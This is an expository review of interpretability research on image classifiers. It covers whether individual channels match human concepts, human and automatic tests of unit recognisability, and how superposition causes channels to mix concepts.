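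The same study explains why random directions had looked so meaningful. For most concepts, the best original channel had a higher IoU and more consistent-looking top images than the best rotated channel. For some concepts, such as heads, the rotated channel's top images also looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. Looking only at top images can therefore hide a difference that appears across the whole dataset.

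In a random rotation of 256 channels, each new unit mixes all the old ones, with a typical weight of about 1/16 for each. Channels match concepts much better than these arbitrary mixtures do, but a carefully chosen mixture might match them better still, so the experiment does not show that channels are the best directions.

### Layers, architectures and training

The type of concept that channels respond to changes with depth. Of the 57 channels in AlexNet's first layer that people could describe, 55 responded to colours or textures. At conv5, 114 of 194 responded to objects, and another 37 to scenes or parts of objects. People usually apply Grad-CAM to conv5, the layer where object labels fit best.

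ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But Zhou and colleagues point out in the extended study that this count favours networks with many channels. When they divided it by the number of channels, VGG ranked first.

Adding channels increases the number of concepts that have a detector, but only up to a point. The researchers tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 channels and replaced the dense layers with the final stage that CAM requires. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but many more concepts had a detector. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 channels did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected. Either AlexNet could not separate more concepts, or separating more would not have helped it classify scenes.

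Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than those trained to recognise objects, probably because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving picture puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour. Retraining AlexNet from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors.

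Batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel's values during training, noticeably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. The researchers suspect that it lets training rotate the channel axes more easily. However, ResNets had the most detectors even though they use batch normalisation throughout.

A channel's label can also change with further training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 channels kept their concept. The other 117 included 47 that switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. One channel switched from white dogs to waterfalls. These similarities suggest that a label such as "dog" may describe only one aspect of what a channel responds to.

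*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up to Network Dissection, still found many interpretable units in the leading networks of its time. It said that training networks to separate concepts better was an open problem.

### Does one channel suffice for a concept?

Network Dissection starts with a channel and looks for the concept that fits it best. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started with a concept instead and asked whether a single channel is enough to represent it, and whether that channel represents only that concept. They mainly tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using 1,189 concepts from Broden, 682 of which have labelled outlines.

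The first task was to outline a concept. Each channel contributes a 1 wherever it exceeds its own top-0.5% threshold and a 0 elsewhere, and a learned weight for each channel determines how much its contributions count:

M(p) = σ( Σ_k w_k · [A_k(p) > T_k] ).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the predicted outline if M(p) is above 1/2. Fong and Vedaldi compared this outline with that of the best single channel on images that they had not used to choose the channel or the weights.

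The second task was to decide whether an image contains the concept. One classifier computed σ(b + Σ_k w_k F_k), where F_k is again the mean of feature map k. The sum in brackets is the same kind that a CAM network computes for a class. The other classifier used only the channel whose weight had the largest absolute value, and learned a new weight for it.

At conv5, the combination of channels matched or beat the single channel for 75.7% of concepts in the outlining task and 88.1% in the classification task. In the first layer, the figures were 91.6% and 87.8%. Even for colours, combinations were up to four times as good as single channels.

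A combination of channels can always match a single channel by giving all the others a weight of zero, so with enough training data it should never do worse. Its failures mostly came from a lack of data or from very small objects. Of 133 classification failures at conv5, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 training images. For the same reason, a combination that only matches the best channel isn't evidence that the concept needs several channels. The size of the improvement is more informative than these percentages. Combinations improved performance two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them.

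The number of channels needed depends on the type of concept. In the outlining task, performance peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the classification task, performance on scenes was close to its best with about 15 channels, and performance on most other types levelled off by 50. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop for parts and materials beyond 8 channels to unstable training. If they are right, the extra channels could still be relevant, and 8 may be too low.

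### Does a channel serve only one concept?

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each channel represented better than any other channel in its layer. In the first layer, about 15% of channels were best for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task and for at least 30 in the classification task. Some sharing is unavoidable because this layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts. An even split would give each channel 10.7 concepts in the outlining task and 18.6 in the classification task. Even at conv5, splitting 682 concepts among 256 channels would give each about 2.7. But the actual split was uneven, and in nearly every layer a substantial share of channels was not best for any concept.

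A channel shared by several concepts does not always mix unrelated things. One conv5 channel outlined sheep, horses and cows well, and it responded most strongly to the animals' torsos. It might have a single meaning, "torso of a farm animal", for which Broden has no label. A channel for both cats and cars would be a much clearer counterexample to the one-concept claim, but counting best matches does not distinguish the two cases.

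The best dog channel also had an overlap of zero for many images that contained a dog, often because its activation did not reach its threshold anywhere in the image. Network Dissection adds up pixels over the whole dataset, so a few images with large overlaps can hide many with no overlap.

### How both results can be true

The rotation experiment suggests that channels have a special status, while Net2Vec suggests that most concepts need several of them. These findings are compatible because a concept can be spread over several channels and still be closer to each of them than to a typical random direction. Suppose a concept's direction gives equal weight to 16 of 256 channels and none to the rest. If the direction has length one, each of the 16 weights is 1/4, so its cosine similarity with each of those channels is 0.25. Its similarity with a random direction is typically 1/√256, or about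 0.06.

The 16 channels are thus about four times as well aligned with the concept as a random direction, and a rotation would remove this advantage. The right combination of all 16 matches the concept exactly, but each channel alone is a poor substitute for it.

The same pattern appears in Fong and Vedaldi's data. For 82% of the concepts with outlines, the IoU of individual conv5 channels was significantly correlated with their weights in the combination, counting negative weights as zero. Channels that detect a concept well by themselves therefore tend to have larger weights in the combination. The concept directions also overlap. In the outlining task, the cosine similarity between the weights for "dog" and "cat" was 0.81, so a channel with a large weight for one usually has a large weight for the other.

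### Newer networks

All of these measurements come from network designs introduced between 2012 and 2016, and the rotation experiment and most of Net2Vec used the oldest, AlexNet. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) compared single channels with combinations of channels in more recent networks in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. They used 19 types of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The table gives the average IoU in the last layer they tested in each network. MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and YOLOv5 are convolutional, and ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

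| Network | Best single channel | 16 channels | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| ViT | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Swin | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

These values are much higher than 0.04, but they cannot be compared with Network Dissection's because Mikriukov and colleagues did not restrict channels to their top 0.5% of activations, and they tested each concept on images that contain it. In the table, the best single channel of a convolutional network achieves 36% to 44% of the overlap that all channels achieve together, so combinations clearly still have an advantage in networks newer than AlexNet.

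Sixteen channels are also no longer enough for objects in Mikriukov and colleagues' test, although the test may exaggerate the shortfall. They made the 16-channel version by setting the smaller weights of the full combination to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi trained new weights for each smaller set.

On this test, single channels in the two transformers match concepts about as well as single channels in the convolutional networks. This bears on Wall and colleagues' objection that transformers lack meaningful channels. The main difference is that in the transformers, 16 channels together match a concept barely better than one channel does, so transformer concepts seem to involve more channels.

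*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) confirms some of the older findings. It labelled the channels of a ResNet50v2 and found relatively more colours and textures in the lower layers and more animals and objects in the higher ones. The ResNet50v2 also had more channels for whole animals and fewer for animal parts than a ResNet50.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested more directly whether units respond only to their labelled concept. It labelled 64 units in a dense layer, not a convolutional one, and checked the labels with new images from Google. For 32 of the units, at least 80% of the images of the labelled concept activated the unit, but many other images did too. The "city" unit was active for 87.5% of city images and 68.6% of other images, and the "cars" unit for 97.5% of car images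 and 72.8% of others. One "snowy mountain" unit was more selective, at 92.5% and 40.8%. For 29 of the 32 units, responses to the labelled concept were significantly stronger than responses to other images, so the labels are informative, but activation alone is weak evidence that the concept is present.

### What depends on the labels

A method that matches channels with labels can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a channel for the corner of a room, which would go unmatched because Broden has no label for that concept. A channel for the legs of wooden stools might get a low IoU with "chair" because it is too specific. The results can also depend heavily on the dataset. The 2026 case study confirmed 32 units with labels from SUN2012, a collection of scenes, but only 19 when it used the same procedure with ADE20K, another scene collection.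 *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which labels units in transformers and a ResNet50, likewise warns that its similarity scores depend on the list of concepts and the images.

One remedy is to combine labels into formulas such as "(cat or car) and white", which can also describe channels that mix several concepts. There are so many possible formulas that researchers usually search only the most promising ones. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. For 9% of channels in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, it found a different formula than the usual search did. But the average IoU for these channels was still low, rising from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet.

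An incomplete search therefore cannot explain the low scores of these channels. Longer formulas would raise the IoU, and a formula of unlimited length could describe any channel perfectly, but nobody would learn much from it. Inaccurate human outlines do not seem to be the main problem either. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaced them with outlines from a segmentation model, and the average IoU hardly changed, going from 0.192 to 0.184 for one range of activations and from 0.115 to 0.117 for another.

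Labels also depend on the labelling method. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied two methods to the same ResNet-50. Network Dissection tended to give concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect, which finds words using a model that matches images to text, tended to give abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Network Dissection's labels changed less across 100 random resamples of the images, perhaps because Network Dissection uses the location of each concept.

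Sometimes the labelled concept is a mixture. Mikriukov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each image and found that the directions for "car" formed clusters. In the networks trained to locate objects, the clusters corresponded to near, middle-distance and distant cars. The label "truck" covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and its directions overlapped with those for cars and buses. A channel that responded only to distant cars would score poorly for "car", even though its meaning might be clear.

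The top-0.5% threshold is the most important limitation for heat maps. Each feature map in AlexNet's conv5 has 169 positions, so Network Dissection keeps less than one position per image on average. CAM and Grad-CAM add up the values at every position, including the moderate ones. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold for two channels that had matched paintings and horses, the best label for both became "brown".

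## Can people recognise what a single channel responds to?

Researchers also use a test that needs no concept labels. It asks only whether people can predict which images activate a channel.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, developed the test on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They measured a channel's activation on an image as F_k, the mean of its feature map. Each trial has three steps:

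1. The participant sees up to nine reference images that activate the channel very strongly and up to nine that activate it least.
2. Two new photographs appear, one from each extreme.
3. The participant picks the one that seems to activate the channel strongly.

If a channel's images have nothing visible in common, participants have to guess, and their expected accuracy is 50%. Scores between 50% and 100% overstate how often participants know the answer, because some guesses are correct. If they know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest, their expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 80% means that they knew the answer in only 60% of the trials.

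Ten participants reached 92% accuracy with photographs as reference images, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no reference images. Correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer with synthetic images than with photographs. The synthetic images came from feature visualisation, a popular technique that generates images to activate a channel as strongly as possible. Borowski and colleagues had meant the photographs as a baseline for this technique. Participants did not score significantly better on channels that looked especially interpretable than on random ones. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants.

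Photographs are known to be ambiguous explanations of what a channel responds to. For example, the photographs that activate a feather channel most strongly usually show birds, so a viewer cannot tell whether the channel responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Participants in the test can still predict the channel's response without knowing which pattern causes it, because the correct answer probably shows a bird too.

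### Nine networks, old and new

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the test to find out whether larger and newer networks are easier to understand. One might expect them to be, because a larger network has more units and so less need to mix several patterns in one unit, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

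The nine networks allowed several comparisons:

| What differs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size, from 6.8 to 89 million parameters | GoogLeNet up to ConvNeXt-B |
| Depth and width | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Convolutional network or transformer | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B |
| Training data, 1 million or 400 million images | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each with a CLIP version |
| Training against adversarial images | ResNet-50, Robust ResNet-50 |

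Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each network. The units were channels in the convolutional networks and feedforward-layer neurons in the transformers. At least 63 people took part for each network, and 30 people judged each unit. The published dataset covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. People did worse on ConvNeXt and ViT than on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but was unrelated to how well people did. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on, and least for the more accurate classifiers. Training against adversarial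 images made the synthetic images more useful, but photographs still worked far better.

These results rule out a large benefit from scale, but not a small one. The researchers chose enough units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant.

Synthetic images have improved since then. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated generated images for 100 features on a scale from 1 to 4. Images from a new method, EnergyDPS, scored higher than those from two earlier methods. The raters saw only generated images, so the result does not show whether the new images are as useful as photographs.

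### Recognisable at the extremes

A channel that responds to several concepts can still get a perfect score on this test. Suppose a channel responds to cats and cars, and its reference images show five cats and four cars. If the two new photographs show a car and a mushroom, everyone will choose the car. A high score is therefore evidence that people can recognise a channel's strongest images after seeing the reference images, but not that the channel responds to only one thing.

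The test also covers a tiny part of a channel's range. In the 2023 study, the strongly activating images came from the top 200 of about 1.28 million, or 0.016%. Borowski and colleagues had chosen extreme images to measure the best possible performance.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. This time, people chose between less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations. The reference images still came from the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where only one image in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to recognise in the original test were not necessarily easy in this one.

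People who recognise a channel's strongest images often cannot predict its moderate activations. They may do worse on this harder test because other patterns cause moderate activations, or because the same pattern is fainter and harder to see. The researchers checked whether moderate activations come from a separate mode of behaviour, which could make the test unfair. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak. This does not rule out a mixture of patterns, since a channel's responses to cats and to cars can overlap in strength.

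### Right answers by elimination

Participants can also succeed without understanding the strongly activating images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, noticed that the weakly activating images often belong to one obvious category. If they all show monkeys and one of the two new photographs does too, participants can tell that the other is the right answer.

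Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, instead of the expected 50%. The test's real baseline is therefore above 50% and differs between networks.

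Differences in baseline affect comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above. But ResNet-50's higher baseline left it less room to improve. It gained 23 of the 40 points available, or 58%, while ViT-B/32 gained about 26 of 46, or 57%. By this measure, the two networks are practically equal.

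In the 2024 study, Colin and colleagues tried to prevent elimination by choosing weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. Accuracy for ResNet-50's channels was 76.2% with this control and 78.8% without it. They looked through the trials and found that the control had only partly worked.

### Automatic scores for 70 million units

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) proposed an automatic "interpretability index" instead. The index is the average similarity, as measured by another neural network, between the five images that activate a unit most.

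To check the similarity measure, Klindt and colleagues built a simulated participant that always picks the photograph most similar to one of the reference images. They compared its choices with people's choices in the 2023 study. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50 and was lower in later ones. The index is therefore least reliable in the late layers, where people usually apply Grad-CAM.

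Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a better substitute, the Machine Interpretability Score. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new photographs that activate the unit strongly and weakly, and E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of reference images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the simulated probability of a correct choice is

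p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] } ),

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. The second square bracket involves only the weakly activating reference images, so it can push p above one half even when the strongly activating ones are uninformative. The automatic score thus allows the same elimination as the human test.

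The score predicts people's accuracy on the test very well. Its correlation with human accuracy on single units is 0.80, and even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 because the number of human answers is limited. The researchers also used the score to choose untested units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, taking the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring in each. The high-scoring units had an average score of 0.99, while the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 new participants took the test on these units, their results were close to these predictions.

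The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest, but units within a network differed much more. The best units scored around 0.95 in nearly all networks, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, the units formed two groups, one with scores typical of other networks and a smaller one with scores just above 0.5. A network that averages 0.85 can therefore include many units that people cannot recognise.

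More accurate classifiers had lower average scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. As a ResNet-50 trained, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognise. Wider layers scored somewhat higher, as one would expect if having more channels reduces the mixing of patterns.

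The relationship between accuracy and interpretability looks different with other measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* scores how clear and how mixed a unit's top images look, and compares the scores with human judgements. It found lower interpretability in transformers, but also in smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. The evidence that more accurate classifiers are harder to understand is weaker than the evidence that they are not necessarily easier to understand.

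### Are other directions easier to recognise?

Klindt and colleagues also used their index to compare channels with other directions in the same layer. They grouped images with similar activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images, these directions had a higher index than the 256 channels. The simulated participant was also more accurate with these directions, including on less extreme images.

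This result is weaker than it looks. The method searches for groups of images that the layer responds to similarly, so we would expect each direction's top images to resemble each other. The researchers also found the same advantage in untrained networks, so it need not reflect anything the network has learned.

They also added pairs of channels together. Most sums were harder to interpret than the clearer channel of the pair, but some were easier. Channels that were already clear had the least room to improve.

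In 2024, Colin and colleagues ran the comparison with human participants. For each of 80 channels per network, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They tested the direction that was most often strongest on these images. A gradient-based check suggested that the networks' decisions depended on these directions at least as much as on the channels.

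| Network and test | Channels | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar categories in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions were significantly easier to recognise than channels in all three experiments, which involved 481 people. They became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while channels showed no significant trend. ResNet-50's learned directions were easier to recognise than VGG16's, but its channels were not.

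The experiment took each direction from the top images of a single channel, so it did not test a set of directions learned for a whole layer. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tested such sets in a small exploratory analysis with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. They found no systematic difference in automatic score between the new units and the original ones. Some learned directions are clearly easier to recognise than channels, but learning new directions does not guarantee an improvement.

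### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The 2026 study *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. It also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of raw units. Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images, or of images with text, and can be used for many tasks.

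The researchers took 559 images and selected the three features that mattered most for each network's prediction on each image. Because many features came up repeatedly, this gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network, and nearly 6,000 in total. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps of where it was active in them. They then did one of two tasks:

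- **Pointing.** They clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score compares the click with a heat map for that photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100.
- **Describing.** They wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A model that matches images with text measured how well the description fitted the photographs, where 0.19 is chance. Another model measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

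The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

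All four foundation models scored lower than the same-sized ViT-B on pointing and on both measures of the descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last in pointing and agreement, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

The scores had no significant correlation with how well the networks classified images, outlined objects or told which patches belong to the same object. They were higher for networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas (a correlation of 0.91 for pointing) and for networks that group broad categories of things as people do. But with only six networks, these explanations are hard to separate, and a moderate effect of accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

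The size of the gap in pointing also depends on the method used to map where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heat maps from a second method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv3 and CLIP also moved ahead of ViT-S.

None of the scores in the table measures a raw channel, and none of the networks is convolutional. The study did not repeat the tasks with the networks' original units, so it cannot show whether the features are easier to recognise than those units. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features with one meaning each, yet people found many of these features hard to locate or describe, especially in networks whose features were active over large areas. Some of the features may still mix concepts. But the results suggest that people may also fail to recognise a channel because it responds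 to a single pattern that is spread over the image or has no everyday name, so a low recognition score does not prove that a channel mixes concepts.

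## Why do channels mix concepts?

Some channels clearly mix concepts. For example, one InceptionV1 channel responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Many others match one concept fairly well, and far better than random directions do. A good explanation has to account for both kinds of channel.

### Why channels line up with concepts at all

A ReLU can filter a concept cleanly only if the concept has a channel to itself, because it acts on each channel separately. Suppose a layer should ignore any evidence weaker than 1, and a patch contains weak evidence of a dog (0.5) and strong evidence of a wheel (2). With one channel for each concept, the dog channel gives max(0, 0.5 − 1) = 0 and the wheel channel gives max(0, 2 − 1) = 1, as intended. If one channel instead carries dog plus wheel and the other carries dog minus wheel, they give max(0, 2.5 − 1) = 1.5 and max(0, −1.5 − 1) = 0. Averaging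 the two channels would recover the dog evidence if there were no thresholds, but here it gives 0.75 instead of 0.

A purely linear layer has no preferred axes, because the next layer can undo any rotation of its output. Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that compress a list of inputs with a matrix W and reconstruct it with the transpose Wᵀ. When they added a ReLU to the compressed layer, many of its channels each came to represent a single input.

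This version of the network doesn't need the extra ReLU, however, and training tends to avoid its effect. If the layer has a bias, for example, training makes the bias large enough to keep every channel positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU. One channel can compute max(0, x) and another max(0, −x), and their sum is |x|. With three inputs and six channels, the trained network used this solution, with two channels for each input.

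### Three features in two dimensions

A layer may have many more concepts to represent than channels. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 channels, while the Broden dataset alone has labels for 1,197 concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, they cannot all have their own neuron. But this doesn't prove that channels must mix concepts, since a layer could leave the extra features out.

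**Superposition** is the alternative: the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features in two dimensions. The features have directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

w_1 = (1, 0),  w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2),  w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

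If the features have the amounts f_1, f_2 and f_3, none of them negative, the layer contains the vector h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3. The inner product of any two directions is −1/2, so reading out the first feature gives

w_1 · h = f_1 − f_2/2 − f_3/2.

Each reading thus picks up −1/2 of each of the other features, which is called interference. A ReLU after the readout removes negative results.

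| Amounts present | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The result is exact when only one feature is present. When two are present, the readings are too low, and a weak feature can disappear next to a strong one. A better decoder could still recover both amounts, because the vector h determines them uniquely if at most two features are present. When all three are present, different amounts can produce the same h, so no decoder can tell them apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as the features. A dark red with amounts 1/3, 0, 0 and a salmon with amounts 1, 2/3, 2/3 both become the vector (1/3, 0).

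The coordinates of h can be negative, unlike a channel after a ReLU, but channels that are never negative can also share features. Take four channels and let each concept activate a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so four channels represent six concepts, and each channel responds to three. To read out the concept that uses channels 1 and 2, compute

max(0, (A_1 + A_2 − A_3 − A_4)/2).

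This reading is exact for all six concepts when only one is present. It fails when two concepts that share no channel occur together, because all four channels are then equally active, and three different pairs of concepts produce these same activations.

A Grad-CAM map with the weights 1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2 computes this same reading, including the final ReLU, at every position, so it locates the concept correctly as long as such concepts do not occur at the same position. Computing the reading separately at each position helps, because each activation vector describes only part of the image and probably has fewer concepts to represent than the image as a whole.

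### When sharing pays off

Whether overlap reduces the total error depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that share one number, h = f_1 − f_2. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability q and otherwise absent (0). The readout treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both are present, because h is then zero and it misses both. The expected squared error is therefore 2q². Storing only the first feature and always treating the second as absent gives an expected squared error of q, so sharing is better if q is below 1/2. For features present 5% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

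This advantage requires a nonlinear readout. The best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear readout does not prove that a layer lacks a feature. Studies that search for concepts with weighted sums of channels could therefore miss concepts that are present.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions. In their compression networks, each input feature was zero with a set probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted each feature's error by its importance. When features were rarely zero, a network with five dimensions kept the five most important of 20 features and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important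 ones. A network without the final ReLU never stored features in overlapping directions.

Features that never occur together tended to share space, while features that usually occur together received separate directions if there was room. In networks with 400 equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored. If image classifiers behave similarly, a wider layer stores more concepts instead of giving the existing ones more space. This could explain why people in Zimmermann and colleagues' tests found larger networks no easier to understand.

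The absolute-value networks show how superposition affects single channels. They had 100 inputs and 40 channels, enough to represent only 20 inputs with pure channels. At moderate sparsity, some channels were pure, mostly those for the most important inputs, and others were highly mixed. Many mixed channels had a large weight for one input and small weights for others. Such a channel looks pure when it activates strongly but mixed when it activates moderately. This is one possible reason people's accuracy dropped sharply on photographs that activated a channel only moderately.

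### What the theory of 2026 adds

More recently, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many features can be present at once in a simplified model of superposition. The model stores n features, each either present or absent, in K dimensions, and it succeeds when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the features present in x. If features occur at random and their directions are spread out well, this works with high probability for up to about K/log n features at once, ignoring constant factors. Guaranteeing success for every possible combination of features lowers the limit to about √K.

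The paper derives the exact limit for the most evenly spread directions, which exist only for certain n and K. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, every combination of up to three features can be recovered, but some combinations of four cannot. Larger combinations can often still be recovered, and the paper shows an example with six features.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) calculate how much superposition can reduce the reconstruction error. They replace the ReLU with a power function, t^m, where m is an odd number. Without overlap, the best possible reduction is proportional to qK, where q is again the probability that a feature is present. A linear network can't do better even with overlap. For very rare features, overlap increases the possible reduction to the order of qK^m. With K = 10 dimensions and m =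 3, that is about 100 times the reduction without overlap, ignoring constants. The proof relies on a carefully constructed matrix, and they doubt that training finds solutions of this kind.

These results show that superposition can be useful and that small networks learn it, but they start from a known list of features, which is not available for an image classifier.

### Cars among the dogs

The best-documented example in an image classifier is in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a pure car detector in mixed4c, a layer in the later half of the network. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer's weights spread the car signal over several channels that seem to respond mainly to dogs, and that layer has no pure car detector.

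The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so an inability to tell them apart doesn't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves channels for more important tasks. Later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. This explanation is plausible, but the weights show only that the mixing happens, not what caused it.

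Mixed channels also make the network's connections harder to interpret. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between concepts.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes another case, channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. For each class, the researchers measured how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to channel 1660. The cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions was only 0.47, so the two classes activate channel 1660 through partly different channels in that layer.

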